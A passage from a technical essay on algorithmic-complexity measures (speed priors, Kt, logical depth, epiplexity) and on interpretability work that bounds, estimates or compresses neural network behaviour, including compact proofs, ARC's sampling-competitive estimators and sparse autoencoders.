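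|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 100 | 130 | 10,000 | A |
| Schmidhuber's prior: 2 × length + log₂ time | 260 | 280 | 20,010 | A |
| Kt: length + log₂ time | 160 | 150 | 10,010 | B |
| Length, with a limit of 2^30 steps | excluded | 130 | 10,000 | B |
| log₂ time alone | 60 | 20 | 10 | C |

A is the shortest, B has the lowest Kt, and C is the fastest. Filan and colleagues' variant gives B about a thousand (2^10) times the weight of A. Schmidhuber's original prior gives A about a million times the weight of B, although A runs 2^40 times as long. So a prior that penalises running time can still rank a very slow program first.

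Three of these rules amount to ranking programs by length + c × log₂ time, where c is the penalty for each doubling of the running time. Length alone corresponds to c = 0, Schmidhuber's prior to c = ½ and Kt to c = 1. A ranks first when c is below 0.75, and B ranks first when c is between 0.75 and 987. C, the lookup table, ranks first only when c is above 987, almost a thousand times its value in Kt.

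The example assumes a computer that can go straight to the entry it needs. Filan and colleagues use a machine that has to read its whole program, so C would take at least 10,000 steps on it. The extra steps would add only about three bits to C's Kt value.

### Why speed alone leads to memorisation

Suppose the set consists of 1,000 questions with ten-bit answers, which is why C has 10,000 bits. A and B compute their answers from some rule, so they can also answer questions outside the set, but C has no entries for such questions. All three programs get all 1,000 answers right, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior.

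A prior over running time alone favours C because looking up a stored answer takes less time than working it out. A larger set of questions hardly changes this, because doubling the number of entries in a sorted table adds only one comparison to the search. The prior favours the rule only if applying it is faster than the search, such as when the answer is just the last digit of the question. For most tasks worth learning, a pure speed prior therefore tends to favour a table of the training data.

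A penalty on length prevents this once there are enough data. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives |x| + log₂ |x| plus a constant as an upper limit on Kt(x), because a program can memorise x by simply containing it. This limit grows with the data, while the length of a program that uses a rule stays the same. In the example, each new entry adds ten bits to the table. With 13 questions, the table has a Kt of 130 + 10 = 140 bits, which is less than B's 150. With 14 questions the two are equal, and with more than 14 B has the lower Kt.

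### What speed priors can predict

Filan and colleagues proved the first bounds on how well speed priors predict. A predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time and guesses the next bit, and its loss is the expected number of wrong guesses. Let L* be the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the distribution behind the sequence. If a program can estimate this distribution in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length), then a predictor that uses their variant satisfies

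loss − L* ≤ 2D + 2√(L* × D),

where D grows at most like the logarithm of the number of bits. For a sequence with no randomness, L* is zero and the predictor makes at most about 2D mistakes. Doubling the length of such a sequence therefore adds only a fixed number of mistakes to the bound.

They proved a similar bound for Schmidhuber's original prior, but only for sequences without randomness. For n tosses of a fair coin, the true probability of any sequence of results is 2^(−n), but their method only guarantees that Schmidhuber's prior gives it about 2^(−2n). The resulting bound on the loss grows in proportion to n, which is useless because no predictor can make more than n mistakes. They suspect, but did not prove, that the better bound is false for this prior.

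Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable. Approximating Schmidhuber's prior takes at most exponential time in the length of the data, and approximating the variant takes at most doubly exponential time. For sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time, these bounds fall to polynomial and exponential time, respectively.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time in general, even though speed priors favour fast programs. Filan and colleagues proved this by contradiction. If one of the priors were computable in polynomial time, we could generate a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the bit to which that prior assigns the lower probability. The predictor would be wrong about every bit of this sequence, but the loss bounds allow it only a logarithmic number of mistakes.

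These results apply to a weighted mixture of all programs. They don't show that the single program with the highest weight is the right one, and selecting one network or one explanation is more like picking that program than using the mixture.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth also combines length with time, but it measures a property of an object rather than ranking programs. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Bennett first considered defining a string's depth as the running time of its shortest program. This definition is fragile because a slightly longer program may be far faster. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) describes a version in which depth is the time needed to generate the string with a program at most b bits longer than the shortest.

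If A, B and C were the only programs for some string, its depth would be 2^60 steps for any allowance up to 29 bits. At 30 bits, B comes within the allowance and the depth falls to 2^20. At 9,900 bits or more, it is 2^10. Such drops can be much larger. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) uses a closely related definition and gives an infinite sequence of strings for which one extra bit of allowance reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

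A long string of ones is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program contains the string and just prints it. The digits of π have a short program, but *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) counts them as not shallow because computing them takes a non-negligible amount of time. Deep objects are therefore compressible, but reconstructing them from their short descriptions takes a lot of computation.

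Bennett also proved a slow growth law. As *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. If AlphaZero's weights are deep, no quick computation could have produced them from the rules of the games. But *Feasible Depth* points out that logical depth is not computable, so we can't check whether the weights are deep.

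### What counts as time in a neural network?

A feedforward network passes values once through a fixed series of layers, so it performs the same operations on every input, whatever its weights are. Running time therefore does not distinguish between two settings of the weights in one architecture. For example, the sum network and the difference network from the first section each compute two hidden units and one output. The architecture works like the limit in K^t because it fixes the available time before training starts.

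To apply a speed prior to networks, we have to choose something else to count. Complexity theorists measure circuits, which are networks of gates without loops, by size and depth. Size is the number of gates, and depth (unrelated to logical depth) is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Goldberg and colleagues describe circuits made of threshold gates as a discrete analogue of neural networks. Each threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a certain value. If we leave out the NOT gates on the wires, ARC's circuit has size 15 and depth 4.

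Networks that run equally fast can differ in circuit size. Measured roughly by the number of nonzero parameters, the sum network has size seven and the difference network has size six. A prior over size would therefore assign slightly more probability to the difference network, while a prior over depth would assign both the same probability.

Priors over circuit size and circuit depth also treat memorisation differently. A lookup table for a function with 20 binary inputs has 2^20 entries, or about a million. A circuit can find the right entry by using each input to discard half of the remaining entries, which takes 20 rounds of selection but about a million selectors in total. A depth prior therefore favours the table whenever the circuit for the rule is deeper than 20 rounds. A size prior penalises every entry, so it works more like a penalty on description length.

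One objection to discussions of speed priors in AI alignment is that they often confuse priors over programs with priors over circuits. A loop in a program takes a few bits to write down however many times it runs, but a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition. Program B is only 130 bits long, but a circuit that followed it step by step would need at least 2^20 layers if each step depended on the one before. A network with 100 layers could not follow B in one pass, so it would have to find a shortcut or store answers. The network's weights may therefore have to implement something quite different from the shortest program for the task.

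There is a formal connection between the two kinds of prior. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem of Allender and colleagues about a measure called KT, with a capital T. KT is the minimum of |d| + T, where d is a description of a string and T is the time needed to find any single bit of the string from d. If the string lists all the outputs of a function with m binary inputs, then its KT, written κ, and the size s of the smallest circuit for the function satisfy

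s ≤ Cκ²(κ² + m) and κ ≤ Cs²(log s + log m)

for some constant C, apart from finitely many small cases. So circuit size corresponds to a measure that adds the running time itself to the length, where Kt adds only its logarithm.

This penalizes slow programs much more heavily. If we add length and time, B's total is 130 + 1,048,576 = 1,048,706 and C's is 10,000 + 1,024 = 11,024. The lookup table now ranks first, and B would rank above it only if the table were more than a million bits long. The theorem is too loose to rank particular networks, though. When κ is 1,000, it allows a circuit of about a trillion gates, multiplied by the constant C.

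A language model's running time varies with the input because the model generates text in tokens (words or parts of words), and each new token requires another pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers can therefore do more steps in sequence than its layers allow in one pass. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures time in arithmetic operations and estimates about two per weight for each token. For a model with 7 billion weights, 10 tokens take about 140 billion operations and 1,000 tokens take about 14 trillion.

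Under Kt, the longer answer would add only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The weights of such a model take 56 billion bits, so even if they compressed a thousandfold, Kt would be almost the same as description length. For a speed prior to affect which large models we select, it needs a much larger penalty on time or a fixed time limit. Anyone who proposes using speed priors against deceptive models also has to specify which of these penalties they mean.

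### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues use a fixed limit to define epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They start from the two-part code of MDL and allow only programs that can compute the probability of any possible data, and draw random samples, within T steps. For random data X, let P* be the program that minimises

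|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X),

with ties going to the smaller program. The length |P*| is the epiplexity of X. The second term, for P*, is its time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to this observer.

We can apply this to the three-program example by treating A, B and C as programs of this kind, the 1,000 answers as the data, and T as the step limit for each answer. With a limit of 2^60 steps, A is the best program, so the epiplexity is 100 bits. Lowering the limit to 2^30 steps makes B the best program and raises the epiplexity to 130 bits. The time-bounded entropy is zero in both cases because the best program gets every answer right.

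With a limit of 2^15 steps, only the lookup table remains, but there is also a very short program that gives all possible answers equal probability. With that program, the data take 10,000 bits in the second term. The two totals are about the same, and the rule for ties favours the smaller program. The epiplexity therefore falls almost to zero, and the time-bounded entropy rises to about 10,000 bits. A table that only stores answers contains no structure in this sense, although a prior over running time would have ranked it first.

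Epiplexity differs greatly from the older measures, K^t and Kt, on the output of pseudorandom generators. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time program can reliably tell apart from a random one. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, each output has a short and fast program that contains its seed, so both K^t and Kt are small. But epiplexity uses a single program for all the possible outputs, and this program cannot contain the particular seed behind each one. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a secure generator the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output and the epiplexity is close to a constant. This agrees with ARC's treatment of hash functions.

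Finzi and colleagues have proved much less about data with high epiplexity. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They call this a very modest amount of structure, and their proof doesn't identify any such data.

In practice, epiplexity is estimated by training neural networks. The size of a network's weights can greatly overstate how much it has learned, so the estimate is based on encoding the training process instead. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes each token of the training data using the network's current predictions, and both then train their copies on that token. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The estimate of the information in the network is the number of bits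 sent minus the number the trained network would have needed to encode the same tokens. If the code length per token fell in a straight line from 10 bits to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate would be 3.5 million bits.

The argument that this method separates structure from noise is heuristic. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data that another network generates, and they report that the two methods often rank datasets similarly.

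A time limit can make the best model of some data longer than the program that generated them. In Conway's Game of Life, a short rule determines whether each cell on a grid is on or off at each step. Someone with unlimited computing power can predict the grid by applying the rule. Finzi and colleagues argue that an observer with less computing power would instead learn the kinds of objects that appear and how they behave. One such object is the glider, a pattern of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Knowing this helps an observer predict the grid quickly, but to explain why gliders move, we need to follow the rule for four steps.

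## Does preferring short explanations amount to preferring fast computations?

A commenter on Nanda's list compared a preference for simple explanations of a particular computation to a speed prior, presumably because, without a shortcut, the explanation of an output is the computation trace, which gets longer with every step. Another commenter replied that the length of an explanation should have little to do with running time. We can prove something about a loop in a program by using a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass, without writing out every pass.

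### Loops with and without a shortcut

Take a program that starts with a total of 0 and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. For n = 1,000,000,000, the trace has a billion lines. The invariant is that once the program has added i, the total is i(i + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when i and the total are both 0. If it is true for i, then adding i + 1 gives

i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2,

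so it is also true for i + 1. The final total is therefore 500,000,000,500,000,000. With n = 10^18 the loop would take a billion times as long, but only the number we substitute at the end of the proof would change.

Suppose a program applies the hash function SHA-512 to a short text, then to the result, and so on, a million times. The only known way to explain why the final result is some string x is to go through the steps. Recording only the two new numbers from each round of SHA-512 takes about 10 billion bits for a million applications and 20 billion for two million. In this case the length of the explanation does follow the running time, and much more closely than Kt does, since the second million applications would add only about one bit to Kt.

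Other properties of the same program are easy to explain. Its result always has 512 bits because SHA-512 always outputs 512 bits. This is also an invariant, and it holds for a million applications or a trillion. So one program can have a very long explanation for one claim and a very short one for another.

An explanation can also be short because most of the trace is irrelevant. Suppose a program tests whether 2^67 − 1 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. After about 194 million divisions it reports that the number is not prime. The explanation is a single multiplication:

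193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2^67 − 1.

The failed divisions do not affect the answer. They would matter if the answer were that 193,707,721 is the smallest factor, because then we would have to rule out all smaller factors.

Some loops have no known invariant that settles the question. The Collatz procedure halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Individual runs are easy to follow. Starting from 27, for example, the procedure reaches 1 after 111 steps, which fit on a page. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved it or found an explanation that covers every run. ARC lists the conjecture among the phenomena that seem to arise from a lack of structure.

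### When one input decides the output

The commenter who made the comparison with speed priors also described the exception, in which one input almost always determines the output of a long computation. For example, suppose a program sets aside its first input and hashes the others a million times. If the first 20 bits of the result are all 0, the program outputs the opposite of its first input. Otherwise it outputs the first input unchanged. If the hash behaves like a random string, the program flips the first input in about one in 2^20 cases, or roughly one in a million.

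A speed prior would penalise this program for its million hashes. The explanation "the output copies the first input" leaves out the hashes and is correct about 99.9999% of the time. But it doesn't identify the exceptions, and the only known way to check whether an input is one is to run the program. Someone who tested the program on 10,000 random inputs would have less than a 1% chance of seeing an exception.

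Explanation length therefore depends on the type of claim and on whether there is any structure to exploit:

| Claim | Structure to exploit | No known structure |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Short, such as the sum up to a billion | As long as the trace, such as the result of the repeated hash |
| A general property | Short for any running time, such as the formula for the sum up to n | A trace for every input, or no known proof, such as the Collatz conjecture |

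A preference for short explanations resembles a speed prior only when there is no known structure. Even then, the two can differ a lot in strength, as with Kt and the repeated hash.

### Proofs about trained networks

Trained networks contain some structure and a lot of apparent noise, so it isn't obvious which category they belong in. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. This task, called max-of-K with K = 4, has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. On average, the networks got 99.92% of them right.

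A transformer gives each part of its input a weight, called attention, that sets how much that part influences the result. Gross and colleagues found that their networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as they give a number smaller by one. The networks then copy the numbers they attend to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

They used this understanding to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy. A proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights, an argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights, and a trace of the program running on the particular network. The trace is by far the longest part, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The length of the explanation is therefore the running time of the program that calculates the bound, not of the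 network.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. A much shorter proof uses a fact about how attention combines numbers. For example, the network is certain to get the input 5, 12, 60, 7 right if it is right on all the simpler inputs made from the same numbers that end in 7, include 60, and contain at most one of 5 and 12. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of cases grows with the cube of the range of numbers. Their remaining 100 strategies consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the rest.

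| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| A sub-cubic proof | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same without one refinement | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| A sub-cubic proof with more approximations | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the operations by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. A trivial proof requires no work and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%.

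The refinement in the fourth row shows how knowing more about a network can improve a bound without extra computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The score is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each part gives a bound of 0 + (−10) = −10. This bound is loose because it lets y be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can move that dependence into the first part before finding the lowest values. In the sub-cubic proof, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

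Gross and colleagues also counted how many free parameters each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves about 2^30, one for each of the 64 output scores on each input. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14, and the sub-cubic proofs between 2^12 and 2^13. In general, proofs that relied on less understanding of the network were longer. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that more closely matched the simplified account of attention. Gross and colleagues checked the method on another 604 networks with other values of K, but all of these were small and trained on the same simple task. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, researchers can use such proofs to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal-mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

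### Modular addition and permutations

The networks in the max-of-K experiments contained only attention. Most transformers also have layers of neurons, like the hidden units in the sum network, and these layers are harder to summarise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies such a layer in transformers that add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm, but for this layer they relied on running it on all 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs.

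Yip and colleagues explain the layer's 512 neurons as a way to calculate an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

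This explanation lets us bound the approximation error for all inputs at once. Once we set aside a part of the function that is easy to handle separately, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so the curve can't move far from the top of a rectangle within that rectangle's width. Calculating the bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons. For the main network, the bound is between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the true error is 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because errors above and below the curve partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate by how much.

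Of the 151 networks trained, 100 had neurons that clearly fit the pattern. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies. For 295 of those frequencies, the true errors were all below 10%, and the median bound was 40%. These figures measure the accuracy of the integral in one layer, so they don't guarantee that a network adds correctly.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, which gives 14,400 possible pairs. Previous researchers had proposed two explanations of how networks do this task, one of which uses cosets, equal-sized classes into which the rearrangements can be divided. Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights and proposed a third explanation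 that builds on both.

The checking program constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of its symmetry, this network gives the right answer the highest score by the same margin on every pair, so a single run is enough to find it. The program then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. It counts a pair as correct if the margin is larger than this bound.

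The check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. For about half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks violated the explanation, for example by lacking some of the terms it requires. Among the 55 networks without such violations, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The explanation with cosets gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

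This doesn't refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that someone has to turn an informal explanation into a program, and may make overly pessimistic assumptions in doing so. They therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound as only weak evidence against one.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

The bounds get worse when a network has several parts, each with its own small error. In the max-of-K networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Approximating the product by a single pattern leaves only a small error. But if we approximate each matrix separately and assume the errors combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error is orders of magnitude too large and the proof guarantees almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors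 don't build up.

ARC supported this work, but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 100. If the signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 in size. A proof has to use 100 unless it can show that the signs don't line up, which may be very hard.

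ARC's alternative is to estimate the error with a heuristic explanation, which assumes no structure except what someone has pointed out. The Collatz conjecture has such an explanation. The procedure roughly triples each odd number and then, if the numbers behave randomly, halves the result twice on average. Each odd number is typically about three quarters of the previous one, which explains why the runs come down. But the explanation doesn't rule out a rare number that never reaches 1.

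ARC also produced a heuristic explanation for the max-of-K networks. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees are. But an estimate can be badly wrong if someone has missed a pattern. For example, someone who noticed only the final OR gate in ARC's Boolean circuit would estimate 75% instead of 100%.

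### Is the explanation better than sampling?

Without guarantees, we need another way to tell whether an explanation is any good. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes comparing it with random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. The proposal is called the matching sampling principle. In simplified form, it states that every network has an explanation with which an estimator can achieve

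(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × the variance of the network's output

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. Sampling achieves the same error on average. For a network that outputs 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.005.

An explanation could meet this standard by just stating the average. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over random contexts. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the structure of the network. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. Suppose the explanation suggests an average of 0, and the estimator tries 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2^n, because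 it has no structural evidence that the other inputs also give 1.

Another example combines an explanation with part of a trace. Suppose a circuit has 100 binary inputs but its output depends on only ten of them, and it happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. The explanation specifies which ten inputs matter. The 49% has no explanation, so the estimator has to find it by running through the settings.

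Structure can also save far more time than this. If a harmful output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^(−18). Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately.

Brevity matters little under the principle, which allows an explanation to be about as long as the list of the network's weights. ARC expects many explanations to be incomprehensible to people. The main requirement is that an explanation let an algorithm quickly answer questions about the network's average behaviour. The program that almost always copies its first input would do well by this standard despite its million hashes, because its average output is easy to estimate.

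### Estimating the output of random networks

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. In an MLP, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

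The algorithm describes the distribution of values in each layer without running the network on any input. It represents each distribution by its cumulants, which are statistics of increasing order. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes them, up to some maximum order.

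For layers of n units and a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently small ε, and units that apply a polynomial to their input. In experiments with 256 units per layer, which used the more common rule of replacing negative values with zero, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for the hardware.

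The algorithm was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually not include a single occurrence of the event.

These results support the default assumption of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that unexplained parts behave randomly, since the weights were random. They don't test whether an explanation of learned structure can compete with sampling, because these networks have none. In a trained network, some higher-order cumulants may matter much more, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step, which is still missing, would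 update the advice each time training changes the weights.

The evidence from trained language models is more mixed. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways of estimating how often a transformer will produce a particular rare token. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, methods that analyse the network's internals beat naive sampling, but importance sampling did best. Importance sampling still runs the network on many inputs, favouring those that make the rare token more likely and then correcting for that bias.

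In *Competing with sampling*, ARC suggests that any structure that would mislead an estimator should also make the weights compressible. The explanation that supplies the missing advice could then be a program that is shorter than the weights and rebuilds them in time proportional to their number. Like K^t, this criterion combines description length with a time limit, so it would also exclude the short program that repeats AlphaZero's training.

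ARC no longer thinks this works exactly as stated. A network might first apply a one-way function to its own weights and then use only the result. The structure that matters could be in the result, and a short description of the original weights might not reveal it.

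## What do current interpretability methods make short?

ARC is willing to use explanations that are as long as the list of a network's weights. Most other interpretability researchers want short descriptions, but the methods they apply to trained networks usually shorten the description of the activations or the weights, rather than the explanation of a behaviour. Each method also leaves part of the description uncounted, so a description can look shorter when information has only moved into that part.

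### Sparse autoencoders shorten the activations

A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes on one input. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, this list has 768 numbers for each token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is also a list of 768 numbers. The SAE's encoder calculates each feature's strength, which is zero for most features. Its decoder multiplies each active feature by its strength and adds the results. Researchers train SAEs to reproduce the activations with few active features, in the hope that people can understand each feature.

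Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treated an SAE as a code. A sender transmits the strengths of the features for each activation, and the decoder once. The receiver then reconstructs the activations to within some tolerance. The description length is the bits for the strengths plus the bits for the decoder, and the best SAE is the one with the lowest total among those within the tolerance. With enough data the first term dominates, so they left the decoder out of their calculations. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the first term is at most about

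L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

per token, where log₂ D is the cost of saying which feature a strength belongs to. Making an SAE sparser reduces L₀, but it usually takes a larger dictionary to reach the same accuracy, and this makes each active feature more expensive to name.

They compared three ways of sending GPT-2's activations with B = 7:

| Code | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
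| A typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activations themselves | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible input | 1 | 50,257^128 | 13,993 |

The last code has a separate feature for every sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. It is as sparse as possible, but naming the feature takes about 1,999 bits. The published figure of 13,993 bits comes from multiplying this by B, but the formula adds B, which gives 2,006. This code therefore still takes more bits than the SAE, but fewer than sending the activations directly. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, because the SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes are exact.

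Sparsity and description length can also conflict in much smaller cases. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE with one feature for each has 0.2 active features on average, and coding each feature separately and efficiently takes 0.938 bits per input in total. Another SAE has three features, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". At most one of these is active at a time, so the average falls to 0.19, but the code now takes 0.954 bits. A penalty on the number of active features would therefore favor splitting the properties up even though this makes the code longer. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of inputs, the three features take only 0.685 bits, while the original two still take 0.938.

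A less sparse dictionary sometimes gives a shorter description. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. With separate features for "bird" and "other animal", an average of 0.2 features are active per input, and describing them takes 0.938 bits. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is active, raises the average to 0.3 active features but shortens the description to 0.922 bits.

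Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of various sizes to the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active features contained small fragments of digits, and wide dictionaries with few active features contained something close to whole digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, with features for strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, but MNIST is only one simple dataset, and they picked the best SAE after training instead of training SAEs to give short descriptions.

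Besides brevity, they require that people be able to understand each feature in an explanation without considering all the others, a condition they call independent additivity. Without it, the explanation would not be useful, since 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs. An ordinary SAE's decoder meets this condition because each feature adds its own list of numbers to the result, regardless of the other features.

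### What the dictionary costs

Leaving out the decoder makes little difference for the typical SAE. Its dictionary has 19.2 million numbers, or about 614 million bits at 32 bits each, which adds 0.6 bits per token over a billion tokens. The omission matters when the dictionary grows with the data, as it would if it stored every activation from a billion tokens. Naming an entry in this table takes 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. But counting the dictionary adds 5,376 bits per token, because each entry contains a full activation and is used only once. Testing on new data, which Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend for small datasets, would also reveal the problem with the table.

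Later researchers differ on whether to count the dictionary. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) excludes it by definition, as infrastructure that the sender and receiver share. It counts only the number of active features, so it also leaves out the bits needed to identify which features are active. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) counts which features are active, their strengths, the remaining error, and the dictionary's length divided by the number of tokens it serves.

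Fel and colleagues use this count to compare SAEs with dictionaries whose features come in blocks. A block is a group of directions that are active or inactive together, so one label identifies the whole group. If 32 of 32,768 features are active, naming them separately takes about 362 bits. If those 32 features form eight blocks of four, out of 8,192 blocks, naming the blocks takes about 89 bits. But the sender has to transmit a strength for every direction in an active block, even if only one of them matters.

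To choose the tolerance, they coarsened the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, until its performance suffered. Image classification hardly got worse as long as the activations kept 80% of their variance, but depth estimation needed about 90%. At the looser tolerance of 80%, blocks gave a shorter description than an SAE for every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and the shortest descriptions used two to four directions per block.

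InceptionV1, an older vision model, has a group of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own range of angles. An SAE also has many separate features for these angles, but a single block covers the full circle. Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of SAE features is an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. The length of the description therefore depends on the form researchers assume for a feature, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language.

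These counts all leave out the encoder, which determines the features' strengths, and the words needed to explain what each feature means. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the features and their strengths as the explanation, although strictly someone would still have to interpret them. Even a perfect description of the activations in two successive layers would not show how the network computes the second from the first, because that depends on the weights.

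### Parameter decomposition shortens the weights in use

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into a sum of components, each as long as the full list of weights. APD aims to minimise the description length of the components that the network needs on each input. For example, a network's knowledge that the sky is blue might depend on weights in several layers. If one component contained all of that structure, removing it would make no difference on inputs unrelated to the fact.

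APD's training loss has three terms. The first penalises any difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. The second penalises any change in an output when the network is run with only the few components that contributed most to it, as estimated from gradients. The third penalises complicated components, using an approximation to the rank of their matrices. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction, and a matrix of higher rank combines several such operations.

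Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One of these represents its input features in a layer with fewer dimensions than features, and APD found one component for each feature. The method would be hard to apply to larger models because each component takes as much memory as the whole network. For a model with 67 million weights, 10,000 components would contain 670 billion numbers.

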